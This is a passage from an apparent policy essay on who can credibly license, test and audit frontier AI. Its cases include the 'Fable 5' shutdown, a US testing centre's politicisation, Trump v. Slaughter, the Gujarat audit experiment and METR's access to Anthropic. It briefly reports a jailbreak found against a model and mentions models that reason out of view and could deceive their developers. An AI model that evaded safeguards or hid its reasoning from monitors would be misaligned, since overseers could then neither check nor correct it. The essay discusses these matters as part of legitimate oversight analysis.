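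The approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, was a severe test of these arrangements. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed bound to fail, then reanalysed the data and reported a benefit in one of them. In November 2020 the outside panel considered whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help them. It had not asked the panel whether the drug could be approved on that basis.

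Three panel members resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. A congressional investigation criticised the agency's unusually close dealings with Biogen, and the company abandoned the drug in 2024. But a refusal would have disappointed the Alzheimer's Association and many families, who had campaigned for approval.

An agency may have good reasons to overrule its advisers, and the FDA has done so many other times with much less protest. The damage here came largely from changing the question after the hearing, which made the panel's work look pointless. If an AI authority finds a new reason to grant or refuse a licence, it should reopen the hearing on that reason. Publication also hurt the FDA in the short run, because critics could quote the votes and the agency's own dissenting statistician. But it let them base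 their objections on evidence, as O'Neill's idea of intelligently refused trust requires.

Public trust in the FDA has fallen despite its long record and elaborate procedures. In polls by KFF, a health policy organisation, the share of Americans who trusted the agency for reliable information fell from about two-thirds in mid-2023 to just over half in early 2025. The covid pandemic and disputes over vaccines probably contributed more to this than aducanumab did.

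AI would also be harder to license than drugs. A pill stays the same after approval, while developers keep updating a model. The FDA aims to decide on a standard drug application in about ten months, and by then a frontier model may have been overtaken by its rivals.

### The Fable 5 dispute

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, made participation voluntary. That part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing, but ten days after the signing the government took a frontier model off the market.

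Anthropic had said that its Mythos models were too skilled at hacking for general release. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against such uses, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and reported it to the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw during a White House call on another subject, and officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

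That evening the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger.

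The two sides still disagree about how serious the flaw was and how the company responded. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and another source said the company had dismissed the government's concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call only asked the company to take the model down, without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic later tested the jailbreak on other models and reported that several weaker ones could find the same software flaws. It also said that researchers at the government's own testing centre considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If these reports are accurate, the order is hard to explain, but Anthropic has a stake in the dispute.

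The government says it had its own evidence. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He added that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

The legal basis was new. Lawfare explains that the department can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a letter, without the public consultation that a regulation needs. The letter in this case treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three of the department's advisory opinions had taken the opposite view of remote access to software, and that Congress was considering a bill to grant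 this power. One of the rules cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The government partly relaxed the controls on June 26 and lifted them on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to cooperate on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity, and that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

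### A licence without a licensing law

The dispute showed that an American government can stop the release of a frontier model within hours, at least when the developer is an American company that runs the model on servers it controls. The government can do this without a licensing statute or first winning in court, and it doesn't always have to issue an order. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the government had approved, and ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that it did so at the administration's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the voluntary process.

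The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary in name only. The centre is a progressive think tank and a frequent opponent of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the secrecy, warning that without public rules a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured rival release its own, or give one political party early access before an election. These abuses are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a military contract, so people had reason to wonder about its motives. The government finished its framework for the voluntary process in August but had still not published it by mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The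 Many Open Questions*.

The June order did badly on Tyler's four elements. Anthropic had 90 minutes to make its case, there was no published standard for all developers, and the letter did not explain the danger. Foreign customers had no say, and some European lawmakers began to speak of an American "kill switch". The defence is that officials had to act quickly. If the jailbreak had opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos, as they believed, a month of hearings could have been disastrous. That justifies acting first and explaining soon afterwards, but it does not justify giving no explanation.

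Criticism came from both left and right. The free-market think tank R Street called the order "a bad idea applied badly" in *The Fable Fiasco*. At the July hearing, Democrats objected to making policy through private letters, and a Texas Republican asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. The public's reaction is less clear. In Verasight's poll, taken while the models were offline, most respondents sided with neither the government nor Anthropic.

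Anthropic obeyed the order, disputed it, and repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. That is close to how a losing party behaves when it sees the decision-maker as legitimate. But it is easy to support a process that does not exist yet, and the Swedish experiments give reason to doubt that any company would respond as well after a fair refusal.

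Congress has begun to consider such a process. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, developers' main products can still be suspended with little warning. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and would have to justify the order at a hearing. A court could then review the decision.

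These rules would have given Anthropic most of what it lacked in June. If the company's account of the jailbreak is right, the government could not have met the test. But the bill would be the only route for restricting a model just when the grounds are imminent catastrophe, and the June letter relied on a different ground, the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. A future administration could cite that ground again and argue that the new safeguards did not apply.

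A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has sponsors from both parties. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. Both bills give the decision to a member of the president's cabinet. Voters who distrust the president would have to rely on the hearing and the courts, and on the government scientists who supply the evidence to stay independent of the politicians they work for.

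## Can a government testing body keep its credibility when power changes hands?

The government scientists who test AI models in the United States work for a small centre in the Commerce Department. No statute established the centre, so a president can change its mission or close it without a vote in Congress. It has already passed from a Democratic administration to a Republican one, so its record gives some idea of how a testing body fares after such a change.

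### Three names in three years

The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency better known for technical work than for political disputes. The institute couldn't order companies to do anything, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart and published the results that November, including the tasks they had used.

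Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI when he took office in January 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and companies would still take part voluntarily. But Lutnick told it to assess foreign rivals' models too, and to guard against other governments placing burdensome regulation on American technology.

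These extra tasks put the testers on one side of a commercial contest. In September 2025 the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were weaker and less secure than American ones, and Lutnick presented the report as proof of American dominance. The finding may well be right, and the centre explained its methods, but a sceptic would still want to know whether it would publish an equally bad result about an American model as quickly.

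The centre kept its support in Congress under its new mission. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would have renamed it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. By October the administration had chosen a different name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes the president's preferred term for AI. A new president might well change the name again, and a body that keeps changing its name will struggle to build the public loyalty that protects an older institution.

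### Closer to the White House

CAISSI has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been acting director since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, also cites two former government officials, who asked for anonymity, as saying that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

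An earlier Reuters article, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), points to the same conclusion. It relays a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people deciding AI policy.

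The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure American leadership. Critics told the AP they feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

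The move changes little in law, because the centre already answered to a member of the president's cabinet. No outsider has shown that anyone altered a finding, either. CAISI did more damage to its credibility when it stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Without new reports, people who suspect political interference can no longer read the results and ask other scientists about them, so they have only the government's word.

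### A test with secret criteria

The June 2026 order that invited developers to show their models to the government, Executive Order 14409, keeps even the test itself secret. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. National security agencies build classified tests of how well a model can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends government networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
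3. Developers who have volunteered show a covered model to the government before they give it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The government also hasn't published any criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Selection matters commercially because a company that gets a powerful model early can repair its software before its competitors can. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

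Some of the secrecy is justified. A published hacking test would show attackers which skills the government fears most, and developers could train their models to fall just short of the threshold. But neither reason justifies withholding the rules for choosing trusted partners or a plain account of who decides what. The government has also withheld its framework for the voluntary tests, as CBS News reported in September.

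The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the testing standards. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Their assessments would help guard against honest error and industry influence, but would do less to reassure someone who distrusts the government, since the Defense Department sponsors many of these centres and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

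### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute went through a change of government with less disruption. A Conservative government set it up in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and directed it more towards crime and national security, but it continued to test models and publish research. Its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million.

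The institute's legal position is hardly stronger than CAISI's. It is part of a government department, and no statute sets out its duties or gives it a right to examine models. Labour promised in 2024 to place binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament had passed no such law by December 2026. A minister could therefore redirect or close the institute. Its staff have more protection than the institute does, because British law requires the government to recruit civil servants on merit and requires them to serve ministers of any party impartially.

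No law obliges the institute to publish, but it does so regularly. It gives away its testing software so other researchers can run similar tests, and it sometimes publishes results that developers would rather not publicize. In December 2026, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee. The institute doesn't certify any model as safe.

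The UK AI Security Institute's largest weakness is that it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and in September 2026 the American government interfered with that agreement. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the United States had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a senior American official and another person familiar with the matter. The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. When asked why the United States should go first, an official answered, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

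*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had already declined to submit a model once that month. The administration then changed its mind, and in October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither the White House nor the companies had commented publicly on either report when the news agencies asked, but access seems to have resumed, because the institute's December report covers a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November.

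A foreign tester is useful to Americans who distrust their own government, because the president can't dismiss its staff. But the September episode shows how easily he can cut off the tester's access to models. Some Americans would also discount its findings because it is foreign, much as Republicans trust the European Union less than Democrats do to regulate AI.

### How far a fixed term protects an official

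Reformers usually suggest giving the head of a testing body a fixed term that overlaps with more than one presidency. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has such a term, set by law at four years "unless sooner removed". Erika McEntarfer, Biden's appointee, took up the post in early 2024 after the Senate confirmed her by 86 votes to 8.

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump called the figures rigged, without offering evidence, and fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. Her predecessor William Beach, whom Trump had appointed, called the dismissal groundless. Commissioners do not compile the figures, and the bureau routinely revises them as more employers reply to its survey.

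The dismissal showed that a fixed term by itself only limits how long an official may stay. It also damaged the bureau's credibility in a way that accurate work can't fully repair. The president's opponents may suspect that frightened officials improved any good figures, and his supporters already have a reason to call bad ones rigged. An AI testing body would face the same suspicions if its director were fired over an unwelcome finding about a model.

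Yet the bureau's staff do not seem to have given in to pressure. Five weeks later they published even weaker figures, with only 22,000 new jobs in August and a revised estimate showing that employment had fallen in June. The bureau announces its release dates in advance and makes its methods public, so a missing or doctored report would have been hard to hide. CAISSI has no such calendar, which helps explain how it could stop publishing without an announcement.

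### Protection from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 91 years American law offered a stronger protection than a fixed term. Congress could let a president dismiss members of certain commissions only for cause, meaning inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He did not claim cause, but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

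In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that the FTC uses this power when it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. He concluded that the president must be able to remove its members at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed them to be protected from such removal.

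A licensing authority for AI would almost certainly fall under this ruling, since it would make binding decisions about private companies. On the same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the justices voted 5-4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her post while her case continues. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the exception rests on the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the first national banks. An AI licensing authority could hardly claim the same exception, because it would have no comparable history.

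A body that only tests models and reports the results might still qualify for protection. The court declined to define the limits of executive power and recalled an older case that distinguished powers of "an investigative and informative nature" from the power to take someone to court. But it did not say that Congress may protect officials who have only the first kind. It also left open whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials appointed by department heads, who might include the director of a centre like CAISSI.

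Congress could also put the testing body in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The head of that office serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. But a 1986 ruling prevents Congress from giving executive power to an official it can remove, so the testing body could not license a model or take one off the market. It isn't clear whether it could even force a developer to hand over a model. Under American law, lawmakers now seem to have to choose between a powerful overseer that the president controls and a more independent one that can only report.

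When the 15-year term ends, the president nominates a successor. In November 2026 the Senate questioned Eric Ueland, the deputy director of the White House budget office, about his nomination to lead the accountability office. In *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*, Bracken (2026) reports that Democrats criticised both how the administration had selected him and his ties to the budget director, Russell Vought, who has said that the office "shouldn't exist". Ueland promised to be impartial. He may well be, but secure tenure would also protect a partisan.

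### Party balance, money and the duty to publish

The FTC also had a rule to keep it politically balanced. No more than three of its five members, who serve staggered seven-year terms, may belong to one party, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) and other accounts of the case explain. But the rule doesn't make a president fill the other seats, and after the two dismissals, only Republicans remained.

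The Congressional Research Service suggests two ways to give such a rule more force. Congress could require a minimum number of members to take part before a commission acts, or it could require more votes than one party's members could supply. If a five-member body needed four votes, the three members from the president's party could not act alone. But a president who wanted no action could fire the minority members and leave their seats empty. Testing would then stop, which is a serious drawback for a body whose job is to look for danger. A safer design would let staff test models and publish the results without a vote, and require the larger majority only for restrictions on a company.

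An independent budget would also protect the testers if Congress threatened to withhold money after an unwelcome finding. Congress gave the American centre up to $10 million for 2026, and the House bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called even that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill would not make the budget independent, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

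Some agencies don't depend on an annual vote in Congress for their money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, is funded by the Federal Reserve. But in February 2025 Vought, then the bureau's acting head, told the Federal Reserve that it needed no money for the next quarter. A separate source of money offers little protection if the president can choose the person who asks for it. A testing body's funding would be harder to cut off if the law fixed its budget for several years and required it to spend a minimum amount on testing.

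A legal duty to publish looks the most promising of these protections. *Trump v. Slaughter* doesn't threaten it directly because, as the Congressional Research Service observes, the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about the procedures agencies must follow. It also works whoever is in charge. A law could require the centre to publish its methods, the list of models tested and a summary of each result within a set number of days. For classified findings, it could require a public notice that a test took place and a full report to members of Congress from both parties.

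American car safety testing gives a rough idea of how this could work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes new cars into walls and publishes the data. The president can dismiss its head at any time, but insurers pay for a separate institute that crashes many of the same cars, so someone would probably notice a false result. AI testing lacks this safeguard unless at least two bodies can examine a model, which is another reason British access matters.

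A duty to publish has limits too. Officials can delay a report, classify too much or avoid running a test that might embarrass someone. They also need money. During the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics couldn't collect some of its October data, and it never published an unemployment rate for that month.

### When the government has a quarrel with the company

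Even with these protections for testers, the public may doubt whether the wider government can judge a company fairly while fighting it over something else. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions.

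In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

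The two laws set different tests, so the rulings don't flatly contradict each other. The Pentagon also has an ordinary customer's right to refuse a product whose seller wants a say in how it is used. But the designation goes further than a refusal to buy, because it marks the company as a danger. The Pentagon belongs to the same government that took Anthropic's Fable 5 model off the market in June, and it includes the NSA, whose director decides which models count as "covered".

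If CAISI now reported that a Claude model was unusually dangerous, Anthropic's sympathisers could reasonably wonder whether the testers had felt pressure to say so. If it reported favourably on a company that gets on well with the president, readers could suspect pressure to be lenient. Even if the testers were honest in both cases, readers would have no way to know. Republicans would have the same reason for doubt if a later Democratic president quarrelled with a company run by a Republican donor.

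The California ruling is some evidence that courts can restrain a government that punishes its critics. It is less reassuring to people who also distrust the judges, since they can cite whichever decision they dislike. Courts are also slow compared with AI development. A ruling months later may vindicate a company without repairing the damage to its business or to the reputation of the government scientists who test its models.

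### The case for elected control

Many people think a testing body should answer to the president, and their argument is also about legitimacy. Voters elect the president but not the commissioners. Smith (2026) argues in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commentary for the conservative Daily Signal, that when officials use power badly under a single elected chief, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". If responsibility is spread among officials whom nobody can remove, each can blame the others. Smith adds that power over officials belongs to the president, whichever party wins.

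The court added that independent agencies are not free of politics. Officials who don't have to please the president still need money and approval from Congress, so they tend to follow its wishes instead. In support, Roberts cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who joined the dissent in this case. His point applies to AI, where members of Congress have donors and local employers to consider.

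A tester close to the White House may also get a faster response to an urgent warning than one in a distant office. And how much risk to accept is, as with licences, a question of values that science can't settle. On this view, the presidential control that worries CAISI's critics gives the centre democratic authority, of the kind that political scientists call input legitimacy and trace to elections.

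Slaughter replies in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* that officials who can lose their jobs at any moment can't do them free of political considerations and corrupt schemes. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor adds that independent agencies had been part of American government since 1887, with Congress's consent. Elected legislators protected these officials from being fired at will, so removing that protection also overrides a democratic choice.

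Elections are also a weak check on a body that works in secret. Voters can punish a president for allowing the release of a dangerous model only if they learn that the testers had warned about it. Presidential elections happen every four years, while developers release new models every few months. Because Republicans' and Democrats' confidence in government regulation of AI shifts with the presidency, direct presidential control would probably reassure only one party's supporters at a time.

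The argument for elected control is much stronger for decisions than for measurements. A president can reasonably claim the right to decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks. But winning an election doesn't entitle a president to decide how often the model helped a tester build a working cyberattack, just as it doesn't entitle them to choose the official unemployment figure.

Testing can't be completely separated from political judgment, because someone has to choose which dangers to test for and how bad a result must be to count as alarming. Elected officials could make those choices openly in advance, then leave the scientists to run the tests and publish what they find. A president could still overrule the testers' advice, but would have to do it in public.

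## Can auditors be believed when they depend on AI companies for access or money?

A president can't dismiss private auditors, but they can see inside an AI company only if it lets them in, and some of them also take its money. This dependence gives them a reason to go easy on the company. They may lose the next contract or round of access if they write a harsh report, while a lenient one rarely hurts them unless somebody repeats the work.

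Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, have the same problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business to lose. The bias need not be deliberate. The paper also cites the psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors, who suggest that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

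### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor is independent in fact if the company it audits doesn't influence its judgment, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect that the company does. American securities rules require accountants to be both. The rules disqualify an accountant if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the accountant incapable of impartial judgment. Appearance matters because outsiders can see an auditor's connections and published work but not its judgment.

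METR is a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. Its staff have disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest. Gyges praises METR's candour and does not accuse it of altering a finding, but objects that outsiders have no way to rule this out.

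*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked the evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone who dislikes the movement may expect its sympathisers to exaggerate the danger, while Gyges worries that they will be too gentle with their friends. Cutting every tie to the companies would address Gyges's concern but wouldn't satisfy the movement's critics.

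### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether new terms of work can make a dependent auditor honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants likely to cause serious pollution. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

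Plants shopped around for lenient auditors despite the system's sensible safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Rotating auditors, which Laux recommends for AI overseers, was evidently not enough.

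Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the terms for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, starting in 2009. The other plants kept the old system. The new terms had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
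3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know this might happen. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously good result. Under the new terms, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a drop of about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the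 plants with the new terms, so the improvement came from the terms rather than from better auditors.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new terms. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The fall was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to cut pollution because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

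Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depended on one another, because a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would achieve little if lenient auditors kept winning business. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

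### What AI auditing lacks

AI companies still choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors under the old system. Some evaluators are more financially independent than those auditors were, because they take no fee from the company. METR can do this because it has donors, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But these evaluators still need the company to give them access, which a central fund can't provide.

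AI auditing has no real equivalent of Gujarat's spot-checks. Several organisations may test the same model, but nobody routinely repeats a random sample of an evaluator's confidential work. Doing so would also be harder than in Gujarat, because two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers, while a chemist can take a second reading of waste water. Paying evaluators more when they agree, as the Gujarat scheme did, might punish the one who had noticed something new.

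AI auditors also lack a regulator who acts on what they find. In Gujarat, officials with evidence of a violation could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because plants knew this. Outside evaluators who find a serious danger at an American AI company can usually only tell the company and publish their findings.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

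Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and in October the company let in a team from METR. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It wants outsiders to see that material and report their conclusions. It also expects evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine.

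Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), says they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Under the terms it describes, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed.

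These terms are better than the ones METR had earlier in the year, when the companies participating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) decided which non-public information it could disclose.

METR's first large report after the October announcement showed how much redaction can still matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have been surprising.

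METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason, that the material could help other developers speed up, is plausible, and METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and outside scientists can't check which is right, so they have to take METR's word. That is uncomfortable for anyone who shares Gyges's doubts.

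Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than the one it announced in October, which covers only narrow categories. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR's next reports will show whether the narrower categories let it publish more.

METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic, the company that gave it access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", but wrote in the private version, which METR read, that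 it might plausibly have passed that figure. The public learned of this only because an outsider had seen both versions. METR's conduct is good evidence of independence in fact, although the disagreement was fairly mild and METR might find it harder to publish a finding that threatened a product launch.

Anthropic likened the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR during the assessment, and Gyges objects that the company can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Expelling the team would hurt Amodei's reputation, but letting its access shrink quietly would hurt it less.

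Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish. Accenture is also a business partner that helps other companies adopt Anthropic's models. Its evaluators may be scrupulous, but an accountant with a similar connection to an audit client would struggle to appear independent.

### OpenAI's four assessors

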